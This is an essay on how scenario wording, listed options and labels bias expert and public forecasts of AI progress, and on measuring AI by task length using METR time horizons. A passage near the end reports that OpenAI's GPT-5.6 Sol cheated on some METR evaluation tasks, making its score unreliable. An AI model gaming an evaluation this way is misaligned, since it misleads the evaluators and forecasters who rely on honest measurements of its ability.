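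In February 2026, LEAP ran a shortened version of the economists' survey with its own panel. The economists on that panel gave rapid progress a median of 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey, while the two samples of the public gave 20% and 19%. Karger and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from who took part and when, so this comparison does not show the effect of the display either.

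A control group would have tested the paragraph's effect with almost no extra work, since the software only had to hide it from a random half of the respondents. The 69 economists are too few for a precise answer. If their answers for rapid progress have a standard deviation of 12 points, comparing the two halves would reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more. Among the 401 members of the public, with an assumed standard deviation of 15 points, the same comparison could have detected a difference of about 4 points.

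### Detail that makes a story believable

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The two together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension.

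Tversky and Kahneman reported the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and named the error the conjunction fallacy. The extra detail made the event less probable but gave people a reason it might happen. Forecasters who read only about the suspension had to think of a cause for themselves, and apparently few thought of one as convincing as an invasion. The best-known example, from the same article, describes Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

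Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but its size depends on the conditions. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010), Charness, Karni and Levin found that 58% of individuals made the error when nothing was at stake and 33% when a correct answer earned a small payment. People who could discuss the question in groups of three did better still. Karger and colleagues' respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so they may be less prone to the error than students filling in a questionnaire.

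The Istanbul result is still the more relevant one, because the participants were professionals making forecasts and each saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction by comparing the two. Readers of a capability scenario are in the same position, since they never see the version with fewer details. However, the probabilities in Istanbul were below 1%, and a good story may matter less for a scenario that people already consider fairly likely.

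### Listing what could happen

An AI scenario can also name several ways in which one general thing might come about, as when "game-changing technologies" might be new battery materials or cures for cancer. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why this could make the general thing seem more likely. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true and not its alternative B is:

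P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. This raises the description's support, and people judge the event more probable even though it is the same event. If A and B each have a support of 4, A gets a probability of 50%. If unpacking A raises its support to 6, its probability rises to 60%.

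Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students to estimate the chances that a randomly chosen death had various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. For unnatural causes, students gave 32% when they judged the whole category and a total of 53% when they judged its parts.

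Doctors show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a patient with abdominal pain to physicians and asked them to assign probabilities to a list of diagnoses. When the list was short, the physicians gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. When the list also named some of the diagnoses covered by that phrase, they gave the same possibilities a total of 69%.

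In these experiments, people gave a separate number for each part. Readers of a scenario give one number for a description that mentions only some parts, and the evidence for that case is different. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues tested single descriptions in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). Some participants judged the probability that a person would die of any disease, while others saw the same category with examples added. Adding typical examples (heart disease, cancer, stroke or any other disease) did not reliably change the answers. Adding untypical ones (pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease) lowered the average from about 55% to about 40%.

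Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people understand a category through its typical members. People who read "disease" already think of cancer and heart attacks, so mentioning them adds little. Mentioning cirrhosis draws attention to a rare cause of death and away from the common ones, even though the words "any other disease" still include them. So an atypical example can make people judge a scenario less likely even though it adds no requirement. Tversky and Koehler's theory cannot account for this, because under it, unpacking cannot reduce support. The effect of judging parts separately is well established, but that evidence does not show that a few examples inside a paragraph have the same effect.

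### Reading and imagining scenarios

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. The day before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did. Carroll's explanation, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), was that the imagined outcome came to mind more easily afterwards.

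If a scenario seems more likely because it is easy to picture, one that is hard to picture should seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by telling students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, judged themselves more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, judged themselves less likely to. By this reasoning, readers should give a scenario a higher probability if it describes a robot at the sink, and a lower one if it describes an automated laboratory in a field they have never studied.

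Detailed scenarios can sway experts too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada. They raised their probabilities for the futures they had explored until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to far more than 100%. The flexible thinkers, who tended to be better forecasters, were more susceptible. However, *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Plous, 1989) surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chances of nuclear war and found that picturing it had no reliable effect on their estimates, while a numerical anchor did. None of these studies has had a replication as large as the one for anchoring, so they are weaker evidence.

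In the largest relevant experiment about AI, the texts people read hardly changed their forecasts. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

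The date in the text made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses. If they had anchored on it as strongly as people did on the wheel of fortune, with an index of 0.36, the 34 years between 2026 and 2060 would have produced a gap of about 12 years between those groups. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the three texts increased concern about technological unemployment, but shorter timelines generally did not increase it further. Only the 2060 text raised worry significantly by itself, perhaps because readers found it more credible than a warning about 2026. Participants in a standard anchoring experiment must compare their own estimate with the anchor before giving it. Here they did not have to, which may have weakened the effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that laboratory effects will carry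 over in full to questions about AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a test of a vivid scenario on specialists. The 111 participants, mostly academic researchers, were randomly assigned one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells an emotive story about the near future, and another was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and participants reacted similarly to the contrasting texts. When asked what was implausible in the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

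Field measured agreement, not forecasts. Only 87 people continued beyond the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small could easily hide a shift of half a point on a five-point scale. An even smaller experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did collect probabilities. In it, 42 members of a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four cooperative actions between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. The crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but with about 21 people in each group, this is only a hint. It does illustrate how hard it is to guess which way a scenario will shift forecasts.

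### Three sentences from the rapid scenario

The rapid scenario offers all these mechanisms something to work on. In one sentence, autonomous researchers create technologies such as revolutionary energy-storage materials or bespoke cancer cures. In another, a single agent adapts its own novel into a film, negotiates the contracts and launches the marketing. In a third, the household robot makes the local hot drink, does the dishes and fixes any plumbing problem that arises meanwhile. The table gives the expected effect on the scenario's judged probability, compared with a plain statement of the same general ability:

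| Mechanism | Researchers | Novel and film | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating details as requirements | Little change, since either invention would do | Lower, because each step is a further demand | Lower, because the robot must do every job |
| Anchoring on a number | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Conjunction fallacy | Little change, since the inventions are not linked | Higher, because each step leads naturally to the next | Slightly higher, because the repair has a cause |
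| Support theory | Higher, because the text names two kinds of breakthrough | No effect, because these are steps and not alternatives | No effect, because these are joint tasks |
| Untypical examples | Little change, since cures and batteries are familiar hopes | Lower, if readers associate advanced AI with office work | Lower, because few people picture a robot plumber |
| Ease of imagining | Lower for the research itself, higher for the cures | Higher, since films and contracts are familiar | Higher, since everyone knows a kitchen |

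Support theory concerns alternatives joined by "or", any one of which would be enough. The cancer cures and the energy-storage materials are alternatives, but the robot's tasks are joined by "and", so adding more tasks doesn't add ways for the scenario to come true. Someone who reads quickly may miss this distinction and just get the impression of a world full of remarkable machines.

The novel is the hardest case to predict. Its steps form a neat story, which should make it seem more likely, but they are also a list of demands in an industry that few economists think of first when they think about AI. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger, because each isolated one mechanism with material chosen to bring it out. The effects may also vary from person to person, since a novelist and a robotics engineer will differ in what they find typical, easy to imagine or believable. An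 average of 14% could therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the examples inside an AI capability scenario while keeping the rest the same. Menon and Zhang varied the date, Field varied the whole text, and ESPAI's organisers varied the milestone's name along with other things, including the occupations that respondents considered first. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to briefing packets and measured their opinions before and after. The packets described language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like terms, and a further "Doomsday" packet covered large-scale risks. The same design could test the effect of examples, but these packets varied the style of description.

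In such a test, changes to the wording must not make the scenario easier or harder to achieve, as replacing the novel with a short story would. Sloman and colleagues avoided this problem by adding examples that left the category unchanged. In an AI version, one group could judge the probability that by 2030 a robot will be able to do any household job that an ordinary adult can. A second group could read the same sentence with the words "including vacuuming, laundry, washing up and every other such job", and a third could read "including unblocking drains, hemming curtains, descaling kettles and every other such job". All these jobs already belong to the category, so a consistent respondent would give the same probability in each case. LEAP's February 2026 wave had 706 respondents from the public. Assuming a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of that size split into three groups would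 be large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4 points between any two versions.

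## The range of scenarios on offer

When respondents see slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios side by side, the list itself suggests how much progress the researchers consider possible and which future lies in the middle. Changing the list can therefore shift the probability respondents give a scenario, even if that scenario's text stays the same.

### Starting from equal shares

Partition dependence is the tendency to judge the same event more or less likely depending on how a question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people first give every listed option an equal share and then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. An event that is one of five listed options starts at 20%, but it starts at 80% if the question splits it into four of the five.

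*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study decisions under uncertainty for a living, to give probabilities for the society's size in five years. Each member saw five ranges. For half of them, only the last range was above 1,000 members, and for the other half, four ranges were. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. MBA students with some training in probability did a similar exercise for two stock market indices.

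These results fit a simple formula, which has the same form as the model that Clemen and Ulu propose in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*:

Answer = (1 − k) × own belief + k × equal share

The equal share is the number of listed options that the event covers, divided by the total number of options. The weight k is 0 for someone who ignores the list and 1 for someone who has nothing else to go on. Dividing the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between their equal shares gives a rough estimate of k:

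| Event | Equal shares | Median answers | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members (decision analysts) | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ index ends the year at 4,000 or below (MBA students) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index ends the year at 4,000 or below (MBA students) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1 |

The students' median rating of their own knowledge was 7 out of 10 for the NASDAQ and 0 for the Jakarta index, so the effect shrinks with knowledge. But it persisted even among specialists in probability judging their own society.

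The effect also persists when money is at stake. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* summarises a 2013 study in which people traded contracts on events such as the temperature in Münster. The contracts for 20 to 23.9°C and for 24°C or more had a combined price of 0.85, while a single contract for the whole range above 20°C had a price of 0.71.

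*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), a replication with 603 Americans, found weaker effects than the early experiments. Some participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two outcomes, and their median answer was 24%. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, and their median was 15%. In the original study, the medians were 30% and 15%. Ding and Feldman found no reliable effect on a question about a company in the Dow Jones index or on a choice between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one.

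The effect seems to depend on listing possibilities as separate options rather than as examples within one option. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one option did not raise the probability they gave it, but listing each school separately did. By analogy, adding an invention to LEAP's rapid scenario should affect forecasts less than adding another scenario.

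### Splitting and merging three scenarios

The invented respondent from the unemployment example believed that slow progress had a probability of 40%, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%. Suppose that this person starts from one third each and moves only halfway towards those beliefs, so that k is 0.5. The table shows the answers to four versions of the list:

| List of scenarios | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
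|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 36.7% | 39.2% | 24.2% |
| Slow split into "stagnation" and "slow" | 45.0% in total | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Rapid split into "rapid" and "beyond rapid" | 32.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% in total |
| Slow and moderate merged into "not rapid" | 67.5% together | (merged) | 32.5% |

The respondent's beliefs and the futures that count as rapid are the same in every row, but the answer for rapid progress varies from 20% to 32.5%. It is always above the 15% that the respondent believes, because equal shares raise the figure for whatever people think least likely.

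These errors carry over to forecasts that researchers calculate from the scenarios. If the chance of high unemployment is 5% under slow progress, 10% under moderate progress and 40% under rapid progress, the respondent's beliefs imply an overall chance of 12.5%, while the answers to the original list imply 15.4%. Splitting the slow scenario lowers the 15.4% figure to 13.8%, and splitting the rapid one raises it to 18.1%, provided that the chance of high unemployment in each broad category stays the same.

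For a respondent as well informed as the decision analysts, with a k of 0.25, the answer for rapid progress would vary only from 17.5% to 23.8%. The right k for AI surveys is unknown. The economists gave rapid progress an average of 14.0%, so their average k cannot be above about 0.42, because with a higher k, equal shares alone would contribute more than 14 points. If k were 0.25, their own beliefs would average about 8%.

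### What the range suggests is normal

People can also take a list as information about the world. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours, and the other from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. On the first scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second. People who saw the first scale also gave lower estimates of how much television others watched. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that respondents had inferred the average from the scale and compared themselves with that average.

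Later research suggests that forecasts could be especially vulnerable to the range of options offered. In a web survey of a representative sample, Toepoel, Vis and colleagues found that response scales strongly affected answers, and more so when people had to estimate than when they could answer from memory. Any forecast of AI in 2030 is an estimate. A respondent who sees that the lowest of three scenarios already includes robots that load dishwashers may infer that specialists consider at least this much progress nearly certain. Still, these experiments concern people's reports of their own habits, and panelists who follow AI closely have better information to rely on than the layout of a questionnaire.

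If people treat the range as a guide to what is normal, they should be drawn to its middle. Good evidence shows that this happens when people choose between products. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered some people two cameras, and each camera got half of the choices. Of those who were also offered a third, more expensive model, 57% chose the camera that was now in the middle, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. But choosing a camera is a matter of preference, and a buyer who can't decide may have good reason to compromise.

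Forecasts show no such clear pattern. Karger and colleagues' economists and AI experts gave moderate progress the highest probability, which could reflect a pull towards the middle or what they sincerely expected. The superforecasters gave slow progress a slightly higher probability than moderate progress, so any pull was too weak to make the middle scenario their most likely one. Researchers could measure the pull by giving a random half of respondents an extra scenario beyond the rapid one, so that the rapid scenario is no longer at the end of the list. They would have to allow for partition dependence, because people's tendency to divide probability equally among the options would also shift some of it to the new scenario.

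The labels could also affect forecasts. "Slow" refers to speed, but the text under it describes a level of ability, and how fast AI must improve to reach that level depends on where it starts. The label makes the scenario sound like the disappointing outcome, and the text reinforces this by opening with "this slower-progress future". Respondents who would find the described abilities astonishing may conclude that their standards are out of line with the field's. Researchers could measure the labels' effect by calling the scenarios A, B and C for half of the respondents and removing the matching phrases from their texts.

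### The dispute over the slow scenario

Several of these concerns came up in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after LEAP's first results appeared. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected less could not choose "none of these", and Bouchard argued that such an advanced lowest scenario could anchor their answers. Bouchard thought the lowest scenario should have been one in which AI progress more or less stagnates until 2031 or is only modest.

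Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity that the question asks which scenario matches best, so the slow scenario also covers worlds with less progress than it describes and the rapid scenario covers worlds with more. Murphy considered the panel sophisticated enough to understand this. The question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range. One of them uses the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average probability of 70% that AI would reach one of the top three levels by 2040. The remaining 30% covers outcomes in which AI is less important than electricity.

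Murphy is right that the best-match rule leaves no future without a scenario, which makes the probabilities logically sound, but the list can still influence them. Fox and Clemen's ranges also covered every possible number of members, and their respondents were experts in this kind of judgment, yet the median more than doubled when the ranges changed. A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein is even more relevant to the missing stagnation scenario. They had people judge why a car might fail to start. When they removed some causes from the list, the probability of "all other causes" rose by less than those causes had received when listed. Stagnation is in a similar position because it shares the slow scenario with a description of considerable progress.

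Murphy also argued that a more complete set of scenarios would quickly become very large, and that the extra work would make answers worse. Krosnick (2009) supports the second point: tired respondents may take shortcuts, such as thinking less carefully about what a question means. The extra work would be considerable in the economists' survey, where each additional scenario requires another forecast for every outcome. It would be small in LEAP's own question, because one sentence could describe a world in which AI is no more capable than in 2025, and respondents would only have to enter one more number.

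Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought the results themselves counted against a large framing effect. If respondents had seen the slow scenario as a very high bar, they would have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. Tereick also expected a strong framing effect to produce a mismatch with the answers to other LEAP questions. Bouchard replied that a result of 95% for the slow scenario could equally have been taken as proof that respondents had seen through the framing, and if both a high and a low number count as reassurance, neither is evidence. This is a good answer to Tereick's first argument. The second argument is stronger because a mismatch could in principle reveal a problem, but the other questions differ so much in subject and date that only a large mismatch would be visible.

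Neither side could say how big the effect was. As a rough estimate from the formula, splitting off a stagnation scenario would raise the invented respondent's total for the low end by about 4 points if k is 0.25 and about 8 points if it is 0.5. Rapid progress would lose 2 or 4 points, respectively. If LEAP randomly gave half of its 706 public respondents a fourth scenario, and answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, it could reliably detect a difference as small as about 3 points, enough to show the change at the low end with either value of k. Murphy said that LEAP was testing framing and that results would follow.

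The institute changed how it reported the results. Murphy agreed that they should mention the best-match rule, and Tereick conceded that an option for progress slower than in all three scenarios might have improved the question. A separate objection, to asking what share of a panel would choose each scenario, led to further corrections.

### Different views of the present

Adding a slower scenario would not resolve disagreement over whether AI has already reached the existing slow one. Murphy reported in a reply that some panelists took the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Tereick thought most of the described abilities were close to what AI could already do. Another participant, Toby Crisford, found it hard to believe that anyone could say the scenario had been achieved, given its descriptions of software jobs and hit songs.

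Two respondents who both expect modest improvement by 2030 can give different answers because they disagree about how capable AI was in 2025. If one thinks that AI in 2025 already matches the slow scenario, modest improvement brings it close to the moderate one. If the other thinks that AI is still well short of the slow scenario, the same improvement only just reaches it. Their answers would wrongly suggest that they disagree about the speed of progress. Conversely, someone who considers AI weak today and expects it to advance quickly could give the same answer as someone who considers it strong and expects it to stall.

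For someone who thinks AI has already reached the slow scenario, the label and the text also conflict. Both would point to the slow scenario if AI stopped improving in 2025. But if it improved slowly for five years, the label would still point to the slow scenario, while the text might point to the moderate one. The instructions are to choose the best description of AI at the end of 2030, which favours the text, but a respondent has to notice the conflict first.

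Bouchard suggests several reasons why people judge present AI so differently. Some say AI can write a novel if it can produce any novel, and others only if people would want to read it. Some accept success 80% of the time, while others expect the reliability of a professional. People may also read a scenario's examples as a complete list of what AI can do or as a sample of thousands of abilities. LEAP's definition of reliability addresses the disagreement about success rates, but its instructions can't ensure that everyone applies the same standard to the systems they use at work.

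Crisford proposed defining slow progress as no significant improvement on 2025 and asking separately about current abilities. The definition would tie the label to a fixed starting point, but respondents who disagree about what AI could do in 2025 would then imagine different worlds. The separate question would reveal that disagreement. Murphy said that the institute had tested versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, but that such additions required extra effort. A full section may have been too long for a monthly survey, but one extra question asking which of the three scenarios best matches AI today would have been enough to compare the forecasts of people who agree about the starting point.

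### The slow scenario and AI in late 2026

The slow scenario describes the end of 2030. Four years earlier, AI had already reached or passed many of its clauses, especially those about work on a computer:

| Clause in the slow scenario | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Reached |
| AI rarely solves difficult problems in a novel way, and breakthroughs come from human-run laboratories | Passed in mathematics; people still run most laboratory science |
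| About half of freelance software jobs that take a person 8 hours | Reached |
| Most customer complaints resolved | Reached for routine complaints; "most" depends on the business |
| Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Stories reached; critics would disagree about novels |
| A 3-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's release | Probably reached, though only a blind comparison could settle it |
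| An assistant's tasks of up to an hour, and a week's holiday planned and booked | AI agents can do these; matching a good assistant's reliability is the harder part |
| No car can drive itself everywhere | Still true, as robo-taxis keep to areas their operators have chosen |
| Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots have done such chores in demonstrations; doing them cheaply and reliably in ordinary homes is less certain |
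| Factory systems handle precise, repetitive jobs such as moving silicon wafers | Reached long before 2025 |

The clearest departure from the scenario is in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution came in 2026. In software, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. The scenario requires success on only about half of the 8-hour jobs.

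Household robots are the best remaining support for Bouchard's view that the floor was too high. In December 2025, Bouchard pointed out that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, tend to expect fast progress but didn't predict household robots that can do various chores until mid-2032. But the slow scenario requires less than a reliable general-purpose robot. Its robots may be slow, need a consistent environment and need occasional human guidance, so the scenario and the Metaculus forecast don't necessarily conflict.

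The table also shows that the slow scenario is only partly a floor, because some clauses state what AI can do and others state what it still cannot do, such as write a novel without heavy editing or regularly find new solutions to hard problems. AI can therefore exceed the scenario in mathematics while falling short of it in kitchen tasks. A panel choosing the best match for such a world would have to decide how much weight to give each.

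These developments weaken the claim that the slow scenario was close to AGI. In spring 2026, when many of the digital abilities it described already existed or were near, LEAP's median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050, assuming it came before 2100. AGI here meant AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The floor may still have influenced the 2025 answers, since a realistic floor can pull people's estimates just as an unrealistic one can.

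They also change what researchers would measure by reusing the scenario. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute still used a slow scenario in its survey of major risks, describing it as a world where AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers". If LEAP now repeated its original question about 2030 and the slow scenario received fewer votes, this might be because panelists had noticed that AI had already surpassed much of what the scenario describes, not because they expected faster progress from now on.

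## Describing capability by how long a task takes a person

The slow and moderate scenarios both describe AI's software skill by the length of the freelance jobs it can do. AI can do "roughly half" of 8-hour jobs in the slow scenario and "almost all" jobs of up to 5 days in the moderate one.

The length of a task in hours defines a capability much less precisely than it seems to. An 8-hour job sounds easier to measure than a prize-worthy novel, and METR publishes measurements in the same unit. Karger and colleagues quizzed their respondents about METR's figure to find out how well they knew the current state of AI. But depending on how a respondent reads "almost all", the moderate clause could require AI that completes 40-hour tasks half the time, or AI with a METR score of well over 1,000 hours.

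### What the clauses leave open

| Question | Fixed by the text | Left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time? | An experienced person's, in 2025 for the 8-hour jobs | Whether that person uses AI tools, as most developers already did in 2025 |
| How familiar with the work? | Nothing | Whether the person knows the client's code or is seeing it for the first time |
| Which jobs? | Freelance software engineering | Whether to count jobs by number, hours or pay |
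| What success rate? | "Roughly half" or "almost all" of the jobs, typically with a professional's reliability | What share counts as almost all, and how often professionals themselves fail |
| At what cost? | No more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same time | Whose time sets the budget, and who pays for failed attempts |

Familiarity with the work can affect how long a task takes as much as skill does. Someone who maintains a program might fix a fault in an hour that would take a newcomer all day, so the same repair could count as a 1-hour or an 8-hour task. The word "freelance" suggests a newcomer, although some freelancers work for the same client for years.

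The survey's cost clause refers to a professional "using the same amount of time", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a freelancer charges $75 an hour, and an AI agent uses $200 of computation to finish the freelancer's 8-hour job in one hour. The agent is well within budget if the limit is the $600 the freelancer would earn for the whole job. If the limit is what a professional would earn in the hour the agent took, $75, the agent is too expensive, yet one that took three hours and cost the same would pass. The clause also sets the limit per attempt, but an agent that succeeds half the time costs twice as much per finished job as per attempt, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked.

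Total spending on agents doesn't show whether an agent meets the clause either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. That is nearly 40 times the daily pay of someone on $150,000 a year, but if the money pays for 40 agents working on separate jobs, each might still meet the clause.

### How METR measures a time horizon

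*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure of AI capability in human terms, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays people to do tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, it counts as an 8-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates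 or times from its own quality checks.

An agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which gives its chance of success at a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the length doubles, the odds of success fall by the same factor, 2^k. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, so the two horizons together give k:

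k = ln 4 ÷ ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The first horizon is about 5.5 times the second, which makes k about 0.81, so each doubling of a task's length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8.

METR's timings suit the freelance clauses in one respect, because METR advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as 2 hours' work for someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the project would be faster. Unlike freelance jobs, however, the tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and easy to score automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole.

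METR also counts a thousand separate 1-hour maths problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A freelancer who spends a week converting 40 web forms to a new system has done a five-day job by the scenario's definition, but METR would call it a 1-hour task repeated 40 times. If an agent converts each form correctly 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 40 right is about 1.5%. On average it would get four wrong, and the client might reject the result or be happy to have only those four left to fix.

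The people METR times also differ in how long they take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a task that takes one person 8 hours could take another 3.5 or 18 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Claims about the trend in AI capability are therefore better supported than a claim that AI has reached a horizon of 8 hours.

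### Running out of long tasks

Much of METR's original task set is now too easy to test the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took 8 hours or more. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

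With so few long tasks, the estimates become very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small technical choices also matter more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the estimates, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

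How evaluators score cheating can matter more than either. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The formula converts these horizons into success rates for the lengths in the scenarios. The table uses GPT-5's value of k, so the percentages are rough:

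| Estimate | 50% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom of range | 5.3 hours | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, central estimate | 12 hours | 58% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, top of range | 66 hours | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 86% | 61% |
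| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Over 94% | Over 82% |

Most of these estimates have AI completing more than half of 8-hour tasks by mid-2026. For 40-hour tasks, the estimates range from about one in six to more than four in five, so even someone who has decided exactly what the moderate clause means can learn little from the 2026 measurements about whether AI meets it.

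Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and describe the capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Adding longer tasks therefore solves only part of the problem, because AI might complete one task that would take a person a week and produce nothing worthwhile on another of the same length.

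### From half to almost all

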